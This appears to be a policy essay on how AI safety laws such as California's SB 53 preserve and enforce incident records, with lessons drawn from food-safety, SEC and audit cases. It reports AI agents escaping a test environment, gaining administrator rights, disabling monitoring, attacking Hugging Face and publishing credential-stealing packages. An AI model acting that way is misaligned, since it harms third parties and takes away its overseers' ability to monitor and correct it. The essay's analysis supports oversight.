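Many incidents wouldn't trigger a report under SB 53. LawAI notes that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require either actual physical harm or harm on a catastrophic scale. An incident in which an agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company will often fall outside all four.

The law therefore relies on companies to save evidence for their own reasons. They want to fix the fault, and they may need the records to defend themselves in court. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises companies to secure the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official one. It recommends saving the logs, noting the versions of the models and tests, limiting access to the files, and documenting the full sequence of prompts and outputs. A legislature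 could make that list a statutory duty with few changes.

Incidents can also take months to become public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. By then, a company that routinely deleted its test transcripts after 90 days would have lost the ones from May. Federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents the same month.

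The EU's AI Act comes closer to a real duty, requiring providers of the most powerful models to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. But as LawAI explains, the act defines "serious" by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission reads the definition more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading doesn't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents had flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

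LawAI wants California to require developers to preserve the evidence of an incident for five years. It also wants the Office of Emergency Services to have the power to compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with outside experts' help. An executive order from the governor had already asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law. On 18 November California published its recommendations, which include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

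LawAI's preservation rule would be a clear improvement, but its value would depend on when the duty began. OpenAI erased the earlier message board on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, while it was fixing what then looked like an internal security problem. A duty that began with the attack would have come too late to save those messages. LawAI also proposes to count any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls as an incident, even if it does no harm. Under that definition, the duty might have begun when OpenAI realized that its agents had gained administrator rights, perhaps a day before it replaced the system. To save such records reliably, a law would have to require companies to keep test logs routinely, before anyone knew of a problem.

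## How violations come to light when nobody routinely reads the records

A test log can't expose a false safety claim until an official asks to see it. California's attorney general is allowed to ask without suspecting a violation, but no official is publicly known to have done so under the new laws, so for now something has to draw an official's attention first.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was right to prefer fire alarms because it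 would otherwise spend much of its time examining conduct that nobody minds. Fire alarms direct it to conduct that has upset somebody, and citizens and interest groups do most of the watching.

Oversight that relies on outside complaints works only if outsiders can tell that something is wrong. A farmer knows when an agency has refused him a subsidy, and he has a reason to complain. But if a developer falsely reports that a model is below its threshold for biological risk and redacts the score that shows otherwise, readers can't tell that the report is false and may never be harmed by it.

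SB 53 relies almost entirely on alerts to bring violations to light. In October 2026, the California attorney general's office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but it didn't explain what the monitoring involved (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

### What could lead an official to ask

| Trigger | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
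|---|---|---|
| A reported incident | That something went wrong, and when | False claims that haven't led to harm; incidents the developer didn't notice |
| An employee's report | Omitted findings, internal objections, which files exist | Anything known only to people who stay silent |
| A complaint based on public documents | Contradictions in what the company published | Anything the company consistently left out |
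| A leak | The text of an internal document | Context, and whether the document is complete |
| Another investigation or lawsuit | Records gathered for a different purpose | Matters outside that case |
| A demand without suspicion | Violations that no outsider has noticed | Reports that the official didn't pick |

A developer can report an incident only if it notices one. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reports. A company whose monitoring has failed may in good faith file no report. Members of the public can also report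 critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports.

Employees are the best source for findings that a company left out. Under California's act, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

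Large frontier developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who reported a problem monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give the first indication of how often employees make such reports.

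Suppose a biologist ran the test in the invented example, and her employer published a summary that omitted the score, then deleted the results. She could still tell the attorney general that the model scored 31 against a threshold of 30, but the attorney general would have no record to check her account against if the company denied it. Retention therefore probably matters most after an employee has spoken up.

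Few employees qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. On a small team, a manager could guess who had complained. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so leaking a document to the press is riskier than sending it to the attorney general. But a leaked memo can be very useful to an investigator because it provides a date, an author and a title to put in a subpoena.

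Lawsuits over other matters can also uncover safety records. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users when California sued over the Hugging Face attack. In November four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents from news reports, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and might find evidence that a company broke SB 53, but only the attorney general can sue for that act's penalties.

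### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The best test so far of a complaint built on public documents came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework contains OpenAI's rules for preventing severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

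The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which violates SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). It argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the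 safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions of the framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Her article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it isn't a neutral account.

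#### Evidence in the system card

OpenAI's position depends on two claims, one about what the framework means and one about what the model could do. The system card contains evidence for and against the second.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, and on the judgment of its own experts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the security company Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

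An outsider can't tell from this whether the model had crossed the threshold, partly because OpenAI hadn't defined it. A finding that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy is only weak evidence that it lacks autonomy when the tests can't measure it well.

The card is clearer about the safeguards. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened. The company conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI has come close to admitting that it didn't meet those requirements.

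#### Records that would settle the dispute

An attorney general who wanted to resolve the matter would need to see:

- earlier drafts of the disputed clause, and messages in which staff discussed it. If they had treated the safeguards as mandatory before any model reached High, the claim of ambiguity would look like an afterthought. A draft that mentioned the autonomy condition would support OpenAI.
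- the full results of the substitute tests, with the reasons OpenAI gave at the time for relying on them.
- minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the evidence, including any dissent.
- the configuration of the internal monitoring system, to see how much of the company's own use it covered.

The company also has an internal Safeguards Report on the risk of people misusing the model for hacking. The system card includes a public summary that omits details that could help attackers. The full report might show what the company thought its framework required, although it deals mainly with misuse rather than the disputed safeguards.

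The first real dispute under SB 53 depends on these records, but the act's retention clause probably doesn't require OpenAI to keep any of them. Even the internal report probably falls outside the clause, because OpenAI summarized it instead of publishing it with redactions.

OpenAI might have violated the act even if it honestly misread its own framework, because the act's good-faith exemption covers statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

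#### The official response

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI safety. It said it couldn't comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. As of early December 2026, no official is publicly known to have acted on the allegation.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026). This time the state opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued, all within about four months of the attack.

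The Midas Project's complaint that a company had skipped a safeguard produced no visible result, while an attack with a named victim led to a lawsuit. This is what one would expect from a system of alarms, though the two cases differ in many ways and the attorney general may have been looking into the complaint privately.

### What a company's own documents can prove

Gallagher describes other disputes in which critics could establish more, or less, from the public documents. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Both numbers were public, so nobody needed a subpoena to find the conflict. The only remaining dispute was over xAI's claim that the rule didn't apply to coding models.

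Resolving Google's case would require private records. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on that model. A record of which model version Deep Think used on 12 February would probably settle this in minutes, but the public doesn't have it.

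A company can also make such complaints harder by choosing which promises become legally binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, the act's requirement that a company follow its framework wouldn't apply. A false statement about catastrophic risk could still violate the act, wherever the company made it.

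### Penalties and deadlines

| Text | Maximum civil penalty | Does it name a missing file as a violation? | General deadline for suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Only if the missing file had such consequences | Never applied |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | One year |
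| RAISE Act, original | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes | Three years |
| RAISE Act, amended | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Three years |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Two years, though courts may exempt the state |

Section 22757.15 of California's SB 53 penalizes four kinds of conduct: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Failing to keep redacted text isn't one of them, unless a court accepts the untested argument that "compliant" covers it. Smaller developers have the same duty to keep the text, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them if they ignore it.

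The attorney general might instead use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and so allows the state to sue over breaches of other statutes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation in its complaint against OpenAI, which would be a trivial penalty for one missing file.

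Penalties under the older law can add up in other cases, depending on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 or more losses of control alleged in the complaint counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to at least $400,000. Courts have counted far more violations when a company misled the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, counting each misleading communication separately. A false safety claim that thousands of customers received could therefore bring a larger penalty under the older law than under SB 53.

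#### When the file outlives the penalty

SB 53 sets no deadline for penalty cases, so the general rule in section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure probably applies. That rule gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. The deadline for claims under the Unfair Competition Law is four years.

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes a transparency report with a false claim on 1 March 2026 and redacts the sentence that contradicts it:

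| Period | What the attorney general could seek over the claim |
|---|---|
| Until 1 March 2027 | SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million, and the Unfair Competition Law's remedies |
| Until 1 March 2030 | The Unfair Competition Law's remedies |
| Until 1 March 2031 | Probably no penalty, although the company must still keep the sentence |

If an employee came forward in June 2028, the redacted sentence would still exist and could prove the claim false. But the $1 million penalty would probably be unavailable, because the deadline for it would have passed 15 months earlier. So four of the five years of retention may not help enforce the penalty that SB 53 created.

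A penalty is sometimes still possible after the original deadline. A new report that repeated the claim would be a new violation with its own one-year deadline. A company under investigation can agree to extend the deadline, and often does so to avoid an immediate lawsuit. Courts sometimes count the time only from when the plaintiff discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. It is unclear whether they would do that for an SB 53 penalty, and the US Supreme Court refused to do it for a federal securities penalty in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013).

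In New York, the time to sue can instead outlast the duty to keep the redacted text. The attorney general has six years to sue under section 63(12) for repeated or persistent fraud, a year longer than the company must keep that text. California's legislature could fix the problem there by giving the attorney general at least as long to sue as the company must keep the file.

### Whether a kept file deters anyone

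In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a decision about costs and benefits. In its simplest form, his condition for deterrence is

p × F > G,

where *p* is the chance that the offender ends up paying, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the violation. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if the left side is larger.

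For a false claim in a transparency report, *p* combines three chances. Something must trigger official interest, the official must demand the records, and the records must prove the violation. The following figures are invented for illustration. If a trigger has a 5% chance of occurring, a demand follows half the time, and the records prove the violation 80% of the time, then a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of

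0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $20,000.

If the company kept no records, other evidence might prove the violation only 20% of the time, which would lower the expected cost to $5,000. Retention quadruples the deterrent in this example, but $20,000 is still tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The gain could be much larger. Suppose an honest report would have delayed a release by a week, costing the company $10 million. Then the penalty couldn't deter the company even if the state caught and proved every violation, because no single penalty can exceed $1 million. Gallagher makes a similar point about the cap, noting that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

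The table varies the penalty and adds a chance that an official will review the report at random. The assumption is that a review leads to a demand for records, with or without a trigger.

| Chance of random review | Overall chance of a demand | $1 million penalty, records kept | $1 million penalty, records missing | $10 million penalty, records kept | $10 million penalty, records missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
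| None | 2.5% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | 12.25% | $98,000 | $24,500 | $980,000 | $245,000 |
| 20% | 22% | $176,000 | $44,000 | $1.76 million | $440,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $800,000 | $200,000 | $8 million | $2 million |

With the $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $20,000 for retention without reviews, $44,000 for a 20% chance of review without retention, and $176,000 for both together. Each measure is worth much more in combination because reviewers need records to read, and retained records help only if someone reads them.

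Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive but raising a fine costs society very little, so a state short of inspectors can compensate with larger fines. In the example, a $40 million penalty with no reviews has the same expected cost as a $1 million penalty with a review of every report. But a judge may hesitate to impose a huge fine on the one company that happens to be caught, and that company would fight much harder. The European Union has chosen larger fines. Under its AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for failing to answer a request for documents. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

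The model leaves out several consequences of being caught. Customers and employees may leave. If proof of a violation cost the company $50 million in lost business on top of the $1 million penalty, the expected cost would rise to about $1 million with records and $255,000 without them. The attorney general could also count several violations in one report, or ask a judge to order changes to how the company operates. A company that expects to be in business for decades may care about these consequences far more than about the penalty.

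The 5% chance of a trigger is also an average of very different cases. After a well-known disaster, the chance of a trigger might be 90% and the chance of a demand 95%. Retention would then raise the expected cost of the $1 million penalty from $171,000 to $684,000. For a false claim that never leads to harm and that no employee reports, the chance of a trigger is close to zero and retention adds almost nothing. On these assumptions, retention does much more to punish violations that have already become visible than to prevent hidden ones.

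### When deleting the file is cheaper

In this calculation, a company also has a financial reason to delete a damaging file. Once an official has demanded the records, the company's expected cost in the example is $800,000 if it has the file and $200,000 if it doesn't. Deleting the file saves $600,000, minus any penalty for the deletion. If that penalty is $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law, the company still saves $597,500.

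The general law on destroying evidence is meant to prevent this, and how well it works depends on when the company deletes the file.

A company is mostly free to delete records that no statute requires it to keep, until there is reason to expect an investigation or a lawsuit. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court accepted that businesses commonly adopt document policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It overturned the accounting firm's conviction over documents shredded as its client Enron collapsed, because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

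The duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's camera system had automatically recorded over a video of an alleged assault on a student. The California Court of Appeal held that the protection for routine deletion ends once litigation is probable or likely, rather than a remote possibility. A court can punish a party that breaches this duty, in serious cases by deciding an issue against that party.

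Public complaints may therefore be useful even if officials don't act on them. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and a reporter asked the attorney general's office about it, the company would have struggled to claim that it couldn't imagine a lawsuit. A careful lawyer would have told it to save the test results and the minutes. It is less clear whether a lawsuit was already "probable," since the attorney general wouldn't confirm an investigation.

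In California, destroying a record that investigators are about to demand is only a misdemeanor. Federal law punishes destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation with up to 20 years in prison, but it doesn't cover a purely state investigation. These penalties give employees a reason not to delete records, because they could go to jail for a deletion that mostly benefits the company.

#### How a retention duty changes the inference

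If a party willfully suppresses evidence, a California judge or jury may consider that when deciding what the evidence would have shown. That could matter more than any fine for the missing file. Suppose the court's inference is strong enough to raise the chance of proving the violation from 20% to 75%. Deleting the file would then save the company only $50,000, and a modest penalty would remove the incentive to delete it.

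A retention duty makes it easier for a court to draw an inference against a company whose records are missing. The company could otherwise explain that it deletes all test logs after 90 days, but under a retention duty that deletion is itself a breach. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that an employer's violation of a record-keeping regulation could justify an inference against it in a discrimination case. California's courts don't have to follow that decision, and SB 53's clause isn't a regulation of employers, but the reasoning would apply fairly well.

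The retention clause would help only with redacted text. A black bar in a published report proves that the company once had the words beneath it, so the company can't plausibly deny that they existed. A missing test log leaves no such trace, and its absence doesn't breach the clause.

#### Writing less down

A company worried about what its records would show can avoid most of these rules by not creating the records. Staff can report a bad result in a meeting without minutes, discuss it in a chat that deletes itself after a day, or write "results reviewed, no concerns" without recording the score. This is much safer for the company than destroying a file later, because the enacted laws don't require developers to document their tests in any particular detail. A duty to keep existing records, without a duty to create them, slightly increases the temptation not to create them.

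A serious developer can only go so far in avoiding records, because engineers need logs to find out why a model misbehaved, and a company that claims it acted reasonably will want evidence of its reasons. METR was able to access more than a thousand transcripts from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's systems routinely recorded its agents' actions.

Judgments are easier to leave unrecorded than logs. OpenAI told Fortune that internal experts had confirmed its conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. If those experts wrote down their reasons, an investigator could compare them with the test results. If they only said "yes" in a meeting, the attorney general could still make them testify, but would have to rely on what they remembered or chose to disclose.

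A law could reduce this problem by requiring a dated record of each assessment, with the score, the threshold and the decision-maker's name. The penalty for lacking that record would have to be at least as large as the penalty for what it might reveal. New York's original act came close, because it required replicable test records and applied the same $10 million maximum to a missing record as to a false statement.

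## What happened with unreviewed record duties in other industries

No official has publicly demanded records under the new AI laws, so there is no direct evidence of how complete those records are. Among industries with longer histories, the closest match is food safety in the United States, where businesses had to keep records that the regulator could demand only in an emergency. Another government office then tested those records when there was no emergency.

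### Tracing 40 foods back to the farm

Under a 2002 law against bioterrorism, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required food businesses to record who supplied each food, who received it and who transported it. The FDA wanted to trace contaminated food from a shop back to a farm. It could demand the records only if it reasonably believed that a food was adulterated and could cause serious illness or death, and businesses then had at most 24 hours to produce them. The FDA had no power to check during an ordinary inspection whether a business was keeping the records.

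For *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, tested the system on 40 products. Staff chose ten kinds of food, including eggs, tomatoes, flour and bottled water, and bought one of each in each of four metropolitan areas. They asked each shop who had supplied the product, asked that supplier the same question, and continued until they reached a farm or the border.

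The search led staff to 220 businesses, of which the record rules covered 118. Most of the others were farms, which were exempt. Staff also interviewed managers between April and September 2007, within a year of the final deadline for complying with the rules.

Staff traced 5 of the 40 products through every stage. Three of these were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop, so the chain was very short. For another 31 products, staff could identify only the businesses that had probably handled them. With one bag of flour, a storage facility had to name every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. Staff couldn't identify even the likely handlers of the last four products (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water) because at least one business in each chain gave no information about its suppliers.

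Of the 118 businesses that had to keep records, 70 failed to supply everything the rules required:

| Required contact details | Businesses that had to keep them | Businesses that didn't supply them all |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 118 | 24 (20%) |
| Recipients | 90 | 47 (52%) |
| Transporters | 118 | 54 (46%) |
| Any of these | 118 | 70 (59%) |

Most of the failures behind the 59% figure were partial. Sixty-four businesses left out some details, such as a complete address or a phone number, and only six supplied nothing. Those six caused all four lost trails, because one missing record anywhere in a chain stops the search. An AI developer's test records are less vulnerable to this problem because one company holds all of them.

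#### Records the rules didn't require

Missing paperwork explains only part of the result. To trace a particular carton or bag, an investigator needs its lot number, which distinguishes one production batch from another. The rules required only processors, packers and manufacturers to record lot numbers, and only if the numbers existed. Only two of the 38 such businesses that staff interviewed broke this rule. But none of the 21 shops interviewed recorded lot numbers, and neither did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage facilities, all of which was legal.

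One ice manufacturer complied without recording any lot numbers, because it had never divided its ice into lots. SB 53 leaves a similar gap for a developer that never writes down a test score.

#### Effects of the duty without inspections

A quarter of the managers who answered the question (26 of 104) didn't know the record rules existed. Half of those at shops didn't know, compared with 13% at processors, packers and manufacturers. Such ignorance is much less likely at a frontier developer, which employs lawyers to follow a handful of new statutes.

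Of the 78 managers who knew about the rules, 43 said they had changed how they kept records, for example by moving from paper to a computer system. This is some evidence that a record duty can change behaviour without routine inspections. It isn't strong evidence, because managers have a reason to exaggerate improvements to a government interviewer.

#### Limits of the food test

The inspector general warned that the results don't represent the whole food supply. The true performance may also have been better or worse than the figures suggest. Managers might have searched harder if the FDA had called about a deadly outbreak. But staff couldn't check whether a business had named all its suppliers, so some answers that looked complete may not have been. Staff also replaced three shops that never responded with other shops, which probably made the results look a little better.

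One of the trails could not be completed because the ice manufacturer had gone out of business shortly after staff bought its product. The AI statutes also have no provision for a company closing, and a start-up could close well before its five-year retention period ends.

The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek the power to request records at any time, and use it to run tracing exercises and to check records during ordinary inspections. The FDA replied that it would consider the idea.

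### California's survey of its own agencies

California recently relied on unchecked self-reporting about AI. A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to publish a yearly list of the "high-risk" automated systems that state agencies use, meaning software that assists or replaces human decisions with serious consequences for people. For the first list, the department emailed a form to 204 agencies. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records that 198 replied and none reported a high-risk system.

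Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, asked for the data behind California's list of high-risk AI used by state agencies and received one spreadsheet with the word "no" for each agency, they write in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*. That answer was plainly wrong for the state's prisons, which had been using COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

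The second list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), has six systems in use, including COMPAS. CalMatters reports that the department found more because it evaluated agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with agencies to question them. This can only partly explain the increase, because the department says it interviewed only the agencies that had reported a system. Such interviews can remove entries that don't belong, and six agencies did withdraw theirs, but interviews can't uncover a system that an agency never mentioned. Embarrassing press coverage of the empty first list may have contributed more to the increase.

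Copeland and Glaberson name two other systems that they believe agencies should have reported, and note that the law sets no penalty for a wrong answer. Each agency decides for itself whether its software meets a vague definition, and answering "no" creates the least work, so dishonesty probably isn't the main reason systems go unreported. A developer deciding whether to include an awkward test result in its summary is in much the same position, except that it has more to lose from a "yes".

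### Messages that never reached the archive

In the securities industry, officials do read the records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines brokerage firms and subpoenas their files when it investigates. Its Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep every message they send or receive about their business. Firms must keep the messages for at least three years, and keep them easily accessible for the first two, according to Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching*. Even so, many firms failed for years to keep a large share of their messages.

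#### How it came to light

The breakthrough was an investigation of JPMorgan's broker-dealer. In a settlement the SEC announced in *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had saved none of those messages. The practice was firm-wide and was not hidden internally. It included managing directors who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages.

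JPMorgan paid the SEC $125 million. The CFTC (2021), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million the same day. The SEC also announced that its findings had led it to investigate other firms, and it invited firms with similar problems to come forward.

By September 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and collected or imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives the agency's later count as 95 actions and $2.3 billion since the start of fiscal 2022. The number of actions is presumably lower than the number of firms because one action can cover several firms. The average is about $24 million per action, far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

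#### What the missing messages did to other investigations

In the years when JPMorgan wasn't saving these messages, the SEC sent it subpoenas and requests in many investigations. The firm often responded without searching its employees' own phones. It later acknowledged that its failures had kept evidence from SEC staff for long periods, and sometimes permanently. An SEC official said the failures had hindered several investigations and forced staff to take extra steps.

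The SEC used its legal power to demand the messages but still received incomplete answers. Reading the archive more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because an archive of official email can look normal while the important conversations take place on WhatsApp. An investigator has to know the other channel exists, or have a second record to compare with the first, as METR did in the Hugging Face case.

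#### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, when announcing the previous year's results, the SEC's current leadership called the messaging cases and some cryptocurrency and dealer-registration cases a "misallocation of Commission resources", the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. The agency argued that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors.

The SEC has since brought fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down 56% from fiscal 2023 and the fewest in more than three decades, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the year's civil penalties for all violations at $343 million. In fiscal 2024, record-keeping cases alone brought in more than $600 million.

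The SEC may also relax the rules. In July it put record-keeping reform for broker-dealers and investment advisers on its agenda (Mondaq, 2026, *SEC Watch*). *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose a change to reduce "compliance burdens" on advisers. Two trade associations had asked for an update in May, citing the messaging cases as evidence that the advisers' rule doesn't suit modern technology (Edwards, 2026, *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks For Investment Advisers*).

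Some enforcement continues. In 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined the broker-dealer Benjamin Edwards $750,000 over unsaved text messages. The firm had banned texting about business but had no procedure for checking whether employees obeyed. FINRA's investigation grew out of a 2022 arbitration award, not a routine inspection. The arbitrators, who were hearing a dispute over the firm's recruitment of a rival's staff, had sanctioned the firm for failing to produce documents and text messages.

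The complaint about investor harm has some merit. A penalty of many millions is hard to justify if the missing messages were mostly about meeting times, and staff who work on such cases have less time to pursue fraud. But nobody can read the messages to check whether they mattered. JPMorgan admitted that evidence was permanently lost, which is a good reason to think some of them did.

A state attorney general would face the same choice about whether to bring a case over a missing safety record. The loss has no obvious victim, unlike the losses in other cases, and a new attorney general can abandon the previous one's priorities. Record duties that depend entirely on an official's willingness to bring cases may therefore be enforced heavily for a few years and then hardly at all.

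We also can't tell from the messaging cases how much the penalties changed behaviour. Firms paid for compliance consultants and new software, and Benjamin Edwards improved its training and monitoring in 2023. But the penalty totals are based on the violations the SEC pursued, so they don't measure how many messages employees still send from their own phones.

### Announcing audits of village roads

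The experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit reduced theft in more than 600 village road-building projects in Indonesia. The projects were in 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

Normally a project had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group of villages to hear that the chance had risen to 100%. Because the selection was random, a later difference between the groups was probably due to the announcement rather than to some villages being more honest from the start.

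To detect theft without relying on the villages' own accounts, Olken had engineers independently estimate the quantity and price of everything that had gone into each road. He then compared their estimates with what the village had officially reported spending. If a village reported buying 100 loads of gravel and the road contained 80, the cost of the other 20 counted as missing.

Missing spending was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that were certain they would be audited, so roughly $8 more of every $100 they reported spending had gone into the road. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this saving more than justified the cost of the audits.

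#### Villagers as monitors

Olken also tested encouraging ordinary villagers to take part in monitoring the projects, as an alternative to government audits. On average this had little effect. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials.

A likely explanation is that a labourer knows whether he got paid, while few people can tell how much gravel lies under a finished road. Fire-alarm oversight of AI developers has the same weakness, because the public can't see whether a safety test took place as described.

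#### How far the result applies to AI developers

Olken found that an announced audit narrowed the gap between an official report and the facts. Officials would want to measure the same gap for a developer's transparency report, which makes the experiment unusually relevant in this one way.

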